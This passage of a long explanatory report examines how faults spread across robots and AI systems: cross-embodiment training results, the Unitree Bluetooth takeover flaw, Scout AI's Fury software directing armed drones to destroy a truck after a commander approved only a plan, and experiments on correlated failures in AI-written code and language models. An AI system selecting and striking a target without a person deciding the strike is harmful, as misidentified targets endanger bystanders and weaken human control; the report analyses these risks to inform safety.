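Zha and colleagues, however, found that most existing models still fail on a new robot after changes as small as a different gripper or camera position. Their own model, LAP-3B, had an average success rate of just over 50% on robots absent from its training, about twice that of the best earlier models. This is compatible with the π0.7 result because π0.7's training had included the UR5e arms doing other jobs, so it only had to combine a known task with a known robot. LAP-3B's test on unfamiliar robots is closer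 to the position of a company that puts its existing model into a new kind of machine.

NaviBridge provides the best comparison for machines as different as cars and drones. Training on data from all the machines together raised the success rate of simulated drone flights to 55%, from 42% for a model trained on drone data alone. A composite driving score rose from 35.2 to 40.7. Ground robots, however, did slightly better with a model trained only on indoor and outdoor ground data than with one also trained on drone and car data.

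The drones improved mostly by staying near the goal after reaching it, which accounted for 194 of the jointly trained model's 242 additional successes. Recordings of ground robots contain many examples of slowing to a stop at a destination, which the drone data apparently lacked.

The cars may have learned the same behaviour. Where both driving models produced safe plans, the jointly trained model's four-second paths were 22 centimetres shorter on average, and in the later stage of the test its score for progress along the road fell by three points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the recordings of robots coming to a stop may be the reason. The effect is small, and joint training made the driving safer overall, raising the share of plans that met all four safety and traffic requirements from 58% to 62%. Still, the same training examples seem to have slightly hindered the cars while helping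 another kind of machine.

This gives some support to Applied Intuition's claim that data from many vehicles can help a drone, but less than it first appears. Only 5% of the training samples came from cars, so the drone probably learned mostly from small ground robots. The simulator also set the drone's altitude. For cars, the model only predicted paths for recorded drives and never drove a real one. Each prediction took about 0.8 seconds on the robot dog's computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

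Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming an End-to-End Autonomous Driving Policy for Urban Navigation of Quadruped Robots*, moved a car's planning software to a robot dog. They kept the software's core networks but had to redefine what counted as a good path. The original rules rewarded staying in the drivable area and making progress as a car would, while the new ones favour pavements and measure progress towards a nearby goal.

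It is also hard to tell what a model has learned from data on another body. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) warns that a gain may come from shared movements, shared higher-level behaviour or simply more varied images, which make a model less sensitive to appearances. A result in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) points towards the visual explanation. A model's average progress on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% after it was trained on 10 to 20 minutes of video from a different robot, with no record of that robot's commands. Video of people doing the tasks raised it to 54.3%, a difference within the margin of error. If seeing the task matters more than seeing a similar robot do it, visual errors are probably also more likely than motor errors to pass between bodies.

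### Contact, recovery and stopping

Object recognition and instruction following transfer fairly well between robots of different shapes, partly because a model can learn both from internet data. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) uses one model for driving and for household robots. It reports record results on 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robotics benchmarks, with training in each field improving performance in the other. The benchmarks cover perception, prediction and planning, but not motor control.

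Physical movement is harder, even on one robot. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives average progress scores of 0.81 when the scenery changed, 0.76 when the instructions changed and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. The newer Gemini Robotics 2 has similar trouble with physical contact. According to company figures in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. Installing a bulb requires lining up the thread and pressing with the right force.

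A very different body adds to the difficulty. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the earlier model, describes using the same parameters to control two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. Each could do some tasks that had been demonstrated only on another robot. Data from the other robots helped the humanoid most, because it had little of its own. But a method for aligning movements between robots helped it less, which the report attributes to the larger difference in shape.

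*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey by Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), defines the embodiment gap as the difference between what robots can reuse and what a particular robot needs before it can act. Task meanings, plans and visual cues are the easiest to reuse. Engineers still have to align the model's outputs with each robot's controller, because the same command to move slightly forward may make one gripper brush an object and another crush it. Contact and recovery from mistakes also depend on the robot's body, and its exact geometry isn't enough to predict how much its gripper will slip.

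Three of the researchers classified 21 groups of methods by where most of the work on a new robot remains. None fell under safety and recovery, which covers stopping safely, retrying and resuming after a failure. They take this to mean that safety and recovery is not yet a central subject of research on such models, not that the problem is solved. The classification involves judgement, since the three initially agreed on a method's full placement in only 7 of the 21 cases, and each method could have only one main category. The survey concentrates on robots that handle objects.

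Domae and colleagues also checked the published record for nine groups of systems and could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions and recoveries for seven of them. This affects how to read every success rate above, because a robot that succeeds in 80% of attempts while a researcher stands by to catch its mistakes is not equivalent to one that succeeds as often alone.

A car, an arm and an aircraft could therefore probably share only the upper half of a single model. That half could use the same knowledge in all three to recognise a person or understand "stop beside the red van". The lower half would have to account for the car's tyre grip, the force the arm is applying and the aircraft's minimum flying speed. NaviBridge signals a stop when its planned movement falls below one metre. A drone with rotors can respond by hovering, but a fixed-wing aircraft would need another safe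 state.

This division also affects which faults are likely to spread. An error in how the arm presses on things should affect only the arm. But if the shared part mistakes a person for a post, all three machines may act on the mistake, even if each machine's own controls work correctly.

### When shared training harms one robot

Abe, Osa and colleagues report a much clearer case of harm in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026). They trained one network to make 16 simulated robots walk: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. The training used recorded attempts and a reward for walking well. They compared this network with 16 separate networks, each trained only on recordings from one robot.

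With expert recordings, sharing made almost no difference. The researchers then used data in which 70% of the recorded steps came from early, clumsy stages of learning. The table shows the resulting rewards for three robots modelled on products of the Chinese company Unitree, and the average for all 16 robots.

| Robot | Trained alone | Trained with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 (robot dog) | 13.76 | 52.39 |
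| H1 (humanoid) | 54.47 | 6.00 |
| G1 (humanoid) | 78.93 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 16 | 39.42 | 37.57 |

The Go2 almost quadrupled its score, while the two humanoids lost nearly all the ability they had shown when trained alone. Each robot's data updates the network's parameters in the direction that would improve that robot's performance. Abe and colleagues found that these updates conflicted more often as the share of poor data and the variety of bodies increased. The humanoids had few similar robots in the data, so the other robots' updates could cancel out the ones they needed. Grouping robots of similar shape and updating the network one group at a time reduced these conflicts and improved performance by up to 39.8%.

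In this experiment, the average score fell by less than 5% while the G1 lost 99% of its score. A company would notice before release that its humanoid could no longer walk, but it would more easily miss a smaller loss, such as poorer recovery from a stumble on wet ground, particularly if it watched the average.

### The Unitree flaw

The physical versions of those three robots shared a different kind of fault, a security flaw in the Bluetooth feature that Unitree owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw, which the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025, let an attacker within radio range take complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

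*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a formal disclosure by the security group AHA!, confirms that the four models are affected and adds that every one of them with current firmware was exposed. It lists tested firmware versions only for the Go2 and G1. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a research paper on the G1, also includes the R1, a third humanoid.

Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids shared much of their software despite having little in common mechanically. According to GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, the firmware of all Unitree models comes from one codebase, MIT Cheetah, which later split into a humanoid branch and a four-legged branch. Either the flaw in the Wi-Fi connection code predated the split or engineers carried it from one branch to the other. Separate branches gave no protection in either case, because that code did not need to differ between the two body types.

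Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Because the robots can walk, an infected one could also carry the attack to machines that the attacker couldn't reach. IEEE Spectrum reported no outbreak, and the researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that actual spread would depend on how owners had configured, updated and operated their robots.

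Unitree was slow to respond after the researchers first contacted it on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years, and stopped answering that month. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

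Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had already begun testing a Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force ignored his attempts to warn it before the disclosure. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks.

Nearly a year later, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws in a version of the G1. The researcher who found them said that in July 2026 Unitree had repaired a weakness in its cloud service that had let one owner's account reach another's robot. As of that report, nobody had verified a firmware release that fixed either flaw.

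Robots that run the same software share its flaws, but they normally fail at different times because they meet different situations. An attacker can deliberately create the same situation for every robot, so a flaw that would rarely cause an accident can still disable many robots at once.

### Learned behaviour, platform code and updates

A fault can pass between robots of different shapes through what a model has learned, the code that runs underneath it, or the channel that delivers updates. The evidence and the repair differ for each route.

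| Source of the fault | Evidence that it crosses bodies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Observed in experiments, most clearly in simulation | Retrain the model and test it again on every body |
| Platform code | Observed in commercial humanoids and robot dogs | Correct the code in every branch |
| Update channel | Inferred from shared firmware and cloud services | Stop the release and restore the previous version |

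The evidence of common failures is strongest for platform code, since the Unitree flaw affected products that people had bought. Platform code is also the easiest to repair in principle, because the same fix should work in a robot dog and a humanoid. Unitree's record shows that this helps little if the fix doesn't reach the robots.

Developers have to correct learned behaviour by adding examples and retraining the model, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. Retraining can also change behaviour they didn't mean to change. Kong and colleagues recorded a ground-robot model's mistakes and retrained it on examples of how to recover from them. Corrections from indoor runs raised indoor success from 232 of 240 tasks to 240, and outdoor success from 211 of 225 to 213. Corrections from outdoor runs raised outdoor success to 214 but lowered indoor success to 230. Differences of two or three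 tasks may be chance, but they are still a reason to repeat the tests after a repair in every setting where the model is used, especially when it also controls a car or a drone.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot security, describes Unitree's G1 humanoid as sharing its firmware architecture, wireless set-up and cloud service with the company's Go2 and B2 robot dogs. A bad update or a compromised server could therefore plausibly reach all three, but there is no public case in which one update disabled both humanoids and robot dogs. Whether that could happen depends on details that outsiders can't see, such as whether Unitree updates both kinds of robot on the same day and whether a robot can return to its old firmware by itself.

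A fault in platform code can also block the update that would fix it. Makris warned that an attacker who had taken over a Unitree robot could secretly stop it from installing new firmware. A correction sent over the network would then reach only the robots that the attacker had missed, and someone would have to recover the others individually.

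## Scout AI's demonstration: one command, a ground vehicle and two armed drones

Scout AI, a defence company founded in 2024 and based in Sunnyvale, California, sells a system in which machines of different makes keep their own control software but share a planner. The planner turns an order in ordinary language into a task for each machine. It sits above the control software, whereas the fault common to Unitree's robots was in the code underlying their movements. Scout AI calls its family of models Fury and the product that commands several machines Fury Orchestrator.

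On 18 February 2026 Scout AI (2026) released a video of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. WIRED reported on what is almost certainly the same test, in which Fury used two armed drones to destroy an empty truck. TechSpot's account is based partly on WIRED's. The company and the press agree on most of how the test worked but give different impressions of how much a person decided.

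### From the order to the explosion

*An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives the order as "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". The table combines Scout AI's and TechSpot's accounts of what followed.

| Step | What the software and machines did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Fury received one instruction in ordinary language | To destroy a blue truck, and roughly where it was |
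| Planning | A model with more than 100 billion parameters divided the mission into tasks | Nothing |
| Approval | Fury showed the commander the plan | To go ahead, according to Scout AI; TechSpot mentions no approval |
| Tasking | Models of about 10 billion parameters on each machine turned the tasks into commands for its drive or flight software | Nothing |
| Approach | The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones | Nothing reported beyond supervision |
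| Search | One drone identified a vehicle as the target, and Fury redirected the others | Nothing reported beyond supervision |
| Strike | The software cleared one drone to detonate its charge on impact | Nothing, according to TechSpot |
| Report | Fury sent back an assessment of the damage | Nothing reported |

Even in the company's account, the commander's last reported decision came before any drone had found the truck. The commander approved an attack on whichever vehicle the software would later match to the description.

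Scout AI says that Fury kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot says the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". Both can be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched. The commander would then have been in the loop for the plan, but on the loop for the strike only if they could still cancel it. Neither account mentions an abort command, and TechSpot reports only seconds between the drones' final approach and the clearance to detonate.

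Other reports describe the approval step differently or leave it out. According to NextGenDefense, Fury verifies the plan before assigning roles, which would mean that the software was checking its own work. The company's statement is probably more reliable on the design, although the company has an interest in emphasising human control. By April, Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* was describing the same test as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission", which fits the steps after approval but omits the approval itself.

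A Pentagon experiment six weeks earlier produced a similar disagreement. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a video of a lead drone and three expendable drones striking three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator says the lead drone will identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the operator chose the particular objects to strike, whereas Scout AI's commander chose a description and a drone found an object that fit it.

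### What the machines share

All the machines in the demonstration depended on one planner, a large AI model. According to Sacra's investment research profile *Scout AI*, the planner can run in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer at the site, while smaller models run on the vehicles and can keep working if the connection fails. A planning error can therefore reach every machine, but if the planner crashes after assigning the tasks, the crash won't necessarily stop them all.

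The smaller models belong to the same family, so the ground vehicle and the drones may share blind spots even though they move differently. Scout AI (2025) describes Fury as a "camera-only" system that learns to drive from data and uses a vision-language-action model. Cameras are cheap, and unlike radar or laser scanners, they emit no signal that an enemy could detect. But without a second kind of sensor, the machine has no independent way to catch a mistake in the images.

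Fury probably shares underlying models with civilian software too. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, told WIRED that the company builds on foundation models from large technology companies and retrains them for mission planning and perception. A weakness in the original model could then remain in both a drone and an office chatbot. Nobody has demonstrated this with Fury, and retraining might remove some weaknesses and add others.

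Each machine keeps its own flight controller or driving software, which Scout AI says Fury does not modify. The orchestrator processes the machine's technical documentation and produces commands in the format that software accepts. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that this lets Fury control equipment from different manufacturers without replacing the code that keeps each machine stable. This approach could save engineers months of writing a separate connection for every drone model.

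It also creates a new place where a shared error can occur. If Fury sends an altitude of 150 metres as "150" and a drone's software reads altitudes in feet, the drone accepts the command because the format is correct, but flies at about 46 metres. Every drone of that type would have the same error, while a different type in the same fleet might fly correctly.

### A misread target description

The order about the blue truck is ambiguous because "500 metres east of the airfield" does not specify where to start measuring. Suppose a hypothetical airfield is 1,200 metres wide from west to east. The commander means 500 metres beyond the eastern fence, but the planner measures from the centre, where maps often place an airfield's coordinates. The search point is then 100 metres inside the fence, 600 metres from the intended place, and a blue fuel truck is parked there.

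The planner has the first chance to catch the error, by detecting the ambiguity and prompting the commander to specify which point they meant. If it doesn't, the rest of its plan will be consistent with the wrong location, so checking the plan for contradictions won't reveal the error.

The commander has the best chance of catching the error, because only the commander knows which truck the order meant. Whether approval works as a safeguard depends largely on what the screen shows. A marker on a satellite image would show at once that the search area is inside the fence. A written plan that repeats "blue truck, 500 metres east of the airfield" would look correct, because those are the commander's own words.

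After approval, the model on the drone looks for a blue truck near the given coordinates and finds one, so it has followed its instructions correctly. It could detect the mistake only if it also had the original order and enough context to determine that the truck was on the airfield. If there had been no blue truck there, the drone might have reported finding nothing, which would have exposed the error, or it might have mistaken a grey truck for a blue one in the evening light.

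Sending a second drone to confirm the target would help less than an independent check. If one plan in 100 contained a misreading of this kind and commanders caught nine out of ten, one mission in 1,000 would go ahead with the wrong target. An independent second check that also caught nine out of ten would reduce this to one in 10,000. A second drone with the same model, cameras and coordinates would probably make the same error as the first, leaving the figure close to one in 1,000.

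The lower-level flight software can reject a command the drone can't carry out, such as too tight a turn, but it has no information about which truck is the right target. It could still stop the attack if someone had programmed a no-strike zone around the airfield. Scout AI says the orchestrator enforces limits on timing and authority across the fleet. A limit stored separately in the flight software would protect better against a planning error, because the orchestrator could not misinterpret it.

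Once one drone identifies the target, Fury redirects the supporting machines, so the mistake spreads to them. The damage assessment may then confirm that the drones destroyed a blue truck at the planned location. Unless a person checks the video against what the commander meant, the records will show the mission as a success.

### Approving a plan instead of a strike

Supporters of orchestration software point to the operator's workload. Breaking Defense reports that most drones still need at least one trained person each for all but the simplest tasks. According to iHLS, operators of a mixed fleet must also watch several sensor feeds, assign roles, keep the machines out of one another's way and maintain communications. An orchestrator could let one soldier without special training command the whole fleet in plain language. Spoken orders would also leave the soldier's hands and eyes free,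 although voice recognition is less dependable than text, especially on a noisy battlefield.

Approving a plan can give a person more control than approving each strike. A commander reviewing a plan can spend ten minutes studying a map, ask a colleague and check for nearby hospitals. Someone who must decide whether to authorise an attack while watching video from a moving drone may have only a few seconds. For a fixed target in an empty area, approving the plan in advance could well be better.

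Its weakness is that the situation can change. A family might stop beside the truck in the ten minutes between approval and impact, and the commander would not have taken them into account. Scout AI says that Fury also adjusts the plan during the mission, but does not say which adjustments need new approval. A different route to the same truck seems a minor change, but a different truck calls for a new decision about using force.

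Engineers could limit an approval to a particular object, area and period, and make it lapse if any of them changed. This would resemble the expiring lease in *Physical AI*, except that it would grant permission to attack rather than to issue commands. Fury's limits on authority may work this way, but Scout AI has not published the details.

Communications pose a harder problem. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants orchestrators that keep working when jamming interrupts the connection. Its guidance, which Breaking Defense quotes, also calls for an accurate display of the connection's state, "preventing false assumptions of control". Such a display would show commanders that they had lost contact with a drone, but wouldn't let them stop it. Jamming can defeat the mission if the drone is designed to hold fire when it loses contact, but if the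 drone continues the attack, humans make no further decisions after approving the plan.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, says the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why", and in the same statement calls for faster attacks (DIU, 2026). These aims can conflict, because adding machines and changing plans faster give the person more to understand in less time. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a related concern, that autonomy erodes human decision-making as AI moves from analysing information to directing operations. With Fury, the commander receives a finished plan and may never learn which alternatives the planner rejected.

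There is little evidence that the system is reliable. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, considers military AI necessary for the United States to remain competitive. But he told WIRED that it is hard to verify that such models will behave reliably, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler tasks such as online shopping. A New Atlas article raises the concern that a model could fabricate a plan and persist with it while the commander tries to stop it.

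A single successful strike provides little evidence about either risk. One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 5% of the time. Showing that it works at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row. Those trials would also have to include several similar trucks, bad light, broken connections and people near the target, since 300 repetitions of the same easy test would miss most of the likely failures.

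### Contracts and tests

Most of Scout AI's publicly known Army work concerns driving. In August 2025 the Army gave Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI agreements worth about $15.5 million in total to fit their software to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, the troop carrier that Applied Intuition had converted in ten days. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reported that soldiers would evaluate the vehicles in May 2026. Scout AI said that the Army could buy up to $150 million worth of units after the 16-month programme. It also said that Edge Case Research would independently validate its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. No results from the soldiers' evaluation appear to be public.

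Scout AI had four Pentagon contracts at the time of the demonstration, according to TechSpot. Defence Blog puts its first-year contracts at $11 million, while *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives that figure for a single contract to build a command-and-control orchestrator called Ox. In April 2026 the company raised another $100 million from investors. It was training its models on all-terrain vehicles at a military base in California, according to OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*. Developments Today's *A Defense AI Startup Moves From Pitch to Field Training* reports that the company intends Fury for logistics first and autonomous weapons later.

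That order would let the company find some faults before they could cause a wrongful strike. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes how the company's engineers record spoken notes during field tests and synchronize them with video and vehicle data, which should help them trace an error from one layer to the next. Supply runs can expose bad maps, lost connections and misread instructions, but they offer much less practice in telling a military truck from a civilian one or deciding when to call off an attack.

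Scout AI was not among the six suppliers that the Army chose in August 2026 for robots to resupply infantry and evacuate casualties. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) lists Forterra, Overland AI and Hendrick among the six. Hendrick, a motor-racing company, built the NOMAD ground vehicle with Scout AI. The Army's announcement does not specify whose software Hendrick will use, so Fury could still be part of the programme.

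The Defense Innovation Unit's $100 million orchestrator competition, which began in January 2026, could provide a better test of what the February video showed. Companies must pass increasingly difficult trials with military operators, and those that fail one drop out. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on 19 November that the programme had advanced and that the Pentagon would publish the results at the end. The announcement names no competitors. Scout AI estimated in February that its strike system needed at least another year of development before use.

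## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail together

One fault can stop every machine that runs the same program. To reduce this risk, a buyer can divide a fleet among suppliers, as the Air Force could with its drones, or run several programs in each machine and compare their outputs. Either approach helps only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately written programs do, first using programs written by students and recently using programs written by AI.

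N-version programming, the technique of comparing answers, dates from 1978. Several teams write a program to the same specification without contact with one another, and a vote decides the output. With three versions, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If each fails independently on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

A majority vote among three programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would therefore fail about three times in a million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. That expense mostly confined the technique to safety-critical systems, such as airliners with dissimilar flight computers, but AI has now made extra versions cheap.

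### The 1986 experiment

The best-known test of the idea was published in 1986 in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from a NASA specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program receives two-dimensional radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results through a table of ANDs and ORs, and authorises a launch only if every entry in the final list is true.

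All the students wrote in Pascal from the same document. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits was wrong, so a failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision.

The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

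Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the hypothesis that the versions fail independently. They had also limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. The experiment therefore showed that engineers can't assume that versions fail independently, but it didn't show that using several versions is useless.

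### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

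P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs written by separate teams fail together more often than the first term alone would give, even if nobody copied anything.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that half of all programs fail on each hard input and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on 500 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25 inputs in a million, but here they both fail on 250. A vote among three programs would not help, because the chance that at least two of them fail on a hard input is also one half. If more than half of all programs failed on the hard inputs, voting would do worse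 than picking one program at random.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a builder that writes software and a verifier that checks it. The variance is replaced by the covariance between the builder's chance of introducing a flaw and the verifier's chance of missing it. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then fewer flaws escape than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller pointed out in 1989 that programs written by teams forced to use different methods might also fail together less often than independence predicts, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A camera and a radar come closer to this than two cameras do, because fog that blinds a camera barely affects radar.

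### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it edit files and run tools. The researchers used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and had each combination write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 programs in total. The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use.

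Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Of the other 21, twelve did not deliver the required program, five delivered a program that crashed and four delivered a program that gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

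The independence test uses K, the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed. If program i failed on fᵢ of the T = 1,000,000 inputs, its failure rate is pᵢ = fᵢ/T. Under independence, the probabilities that no program, exactly one program, or two or more programs fail on an input are

P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

The expected value of K is then μ = TPₘ, with standard deviation σ = √(TPₘ(1 − Pₘ)). The test statistic z = (K − μ)/σ measures how many standard deviations K is from μ. A value above 2.576 rejects independence at the 99% level.

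| Programs | Number admitted | Expected coincident failures (μ) | Observed (K) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.20 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.69 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.93 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.30 |

The 419 in every language comes from one geometric mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake affected two of them. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this error would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

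The paper doesn't give the number of programs that made all 419 errors, but judging by its other totals, it was probably 18 of the 48. Sixteen of these seem to have failed on nothing else, since 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs and a group of 16 contains 120 pairs. In 87 of the 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems, and in 81 they were written in different languages. Using a different agent system or language evidently did little to prevent this mistake.

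Ambiguity in the specification affected two other conditions, which concern angles. It is unclear whether a program should test the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases, because the comparison function that the agents received treats two numbers as equal if they are close relative to their size. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different reading from the reference program.

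Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their results support a narrower claim about ambiguity, because the circle condition, which was hard but clear, accounts for 419 of the 429 coincidences. Ambiguity could matter more outside an experiment. For example, three separately built planners could all measure "500 metres east of the airfield" from the same wrong point, and a vote among them would then accept the wrong location.

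### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and calculated how each would vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple. The worst triple failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program, so voting protected well against choosing a bad program. Of the triples, 11,844, or 68%, never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

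If the programs had failed independently, the triples would have failed about 0.45 times per million, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper (3p², where p is the failure rate of 387.44 per million). The real triples failed almost 300 times as often.

The number of perfect triples also makes the method look better than it is. Since 27 programs never failed, 10,296 triples contain at least two perfect programs, so their majority vote could not have been wrong. Of the other 7,000 triples, only 1,548 got through the million inputs without a failure.

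The gain was modest because many programs shared the circle error. If 18 programs had it, it accounts for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and all other errors account for about 230. Voting removes almost all the failures from the other errors, which were peculiar to single programs, but only about a sixth of those from the circle error, leaving about 131.

The same programs might be more useful during development. Most of the 48 got the circle right, so an engineer who ran several side by side would probably have seen them disagree, then found and corrected the error before release.

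These results all concern one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from published solutions to it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was 44% when the programs came from different models and 27% when they all came from one. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference. No combination did better than the strongest model alone.

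Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72% on edge cases. This is discouraging for use in vehicles, which need a backup mostly in unusual situations.

### Errors that AI models share

Autonomy software increasingly relies on trained models instead of written rules, so the models' own errors also matter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on how often each pair erred together predicted only 2.3%. Lagos and Ávila found that pairwise figures also underestimate joint failures in hardware.

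Chen explains the excess by supposing that a small fraction π of questions defeats every model, while on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. The probability that all of m models are wrong is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged, just as adding channels leaves the shared term unchanged in the beta-factor model. The true π could be lower than the estimate from Chen's data, because 17 problems are few and an error in the answer key would also make all 67 models appear wrong.

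The question format had a large effect on whether the models all failed together. When Chen used 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When he removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Multiple choice lets a weak model guess correctly, which makes it less likely that every model fails on the same question. Driving is closer to the version without options, since a car deciding how to pass roadworks isn't given a list of answers.

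Larger panels of models have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that nine AI judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

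The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

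Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Weak models shared simple mistakes that strong models avoided, such as choosing an algorithm too slow for large inputs. The difference may come from the task. A multiple-choice question that two strong models both get wrong often has one especially tempting wrong answer, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. The two 2025 studies also used models that are now old.

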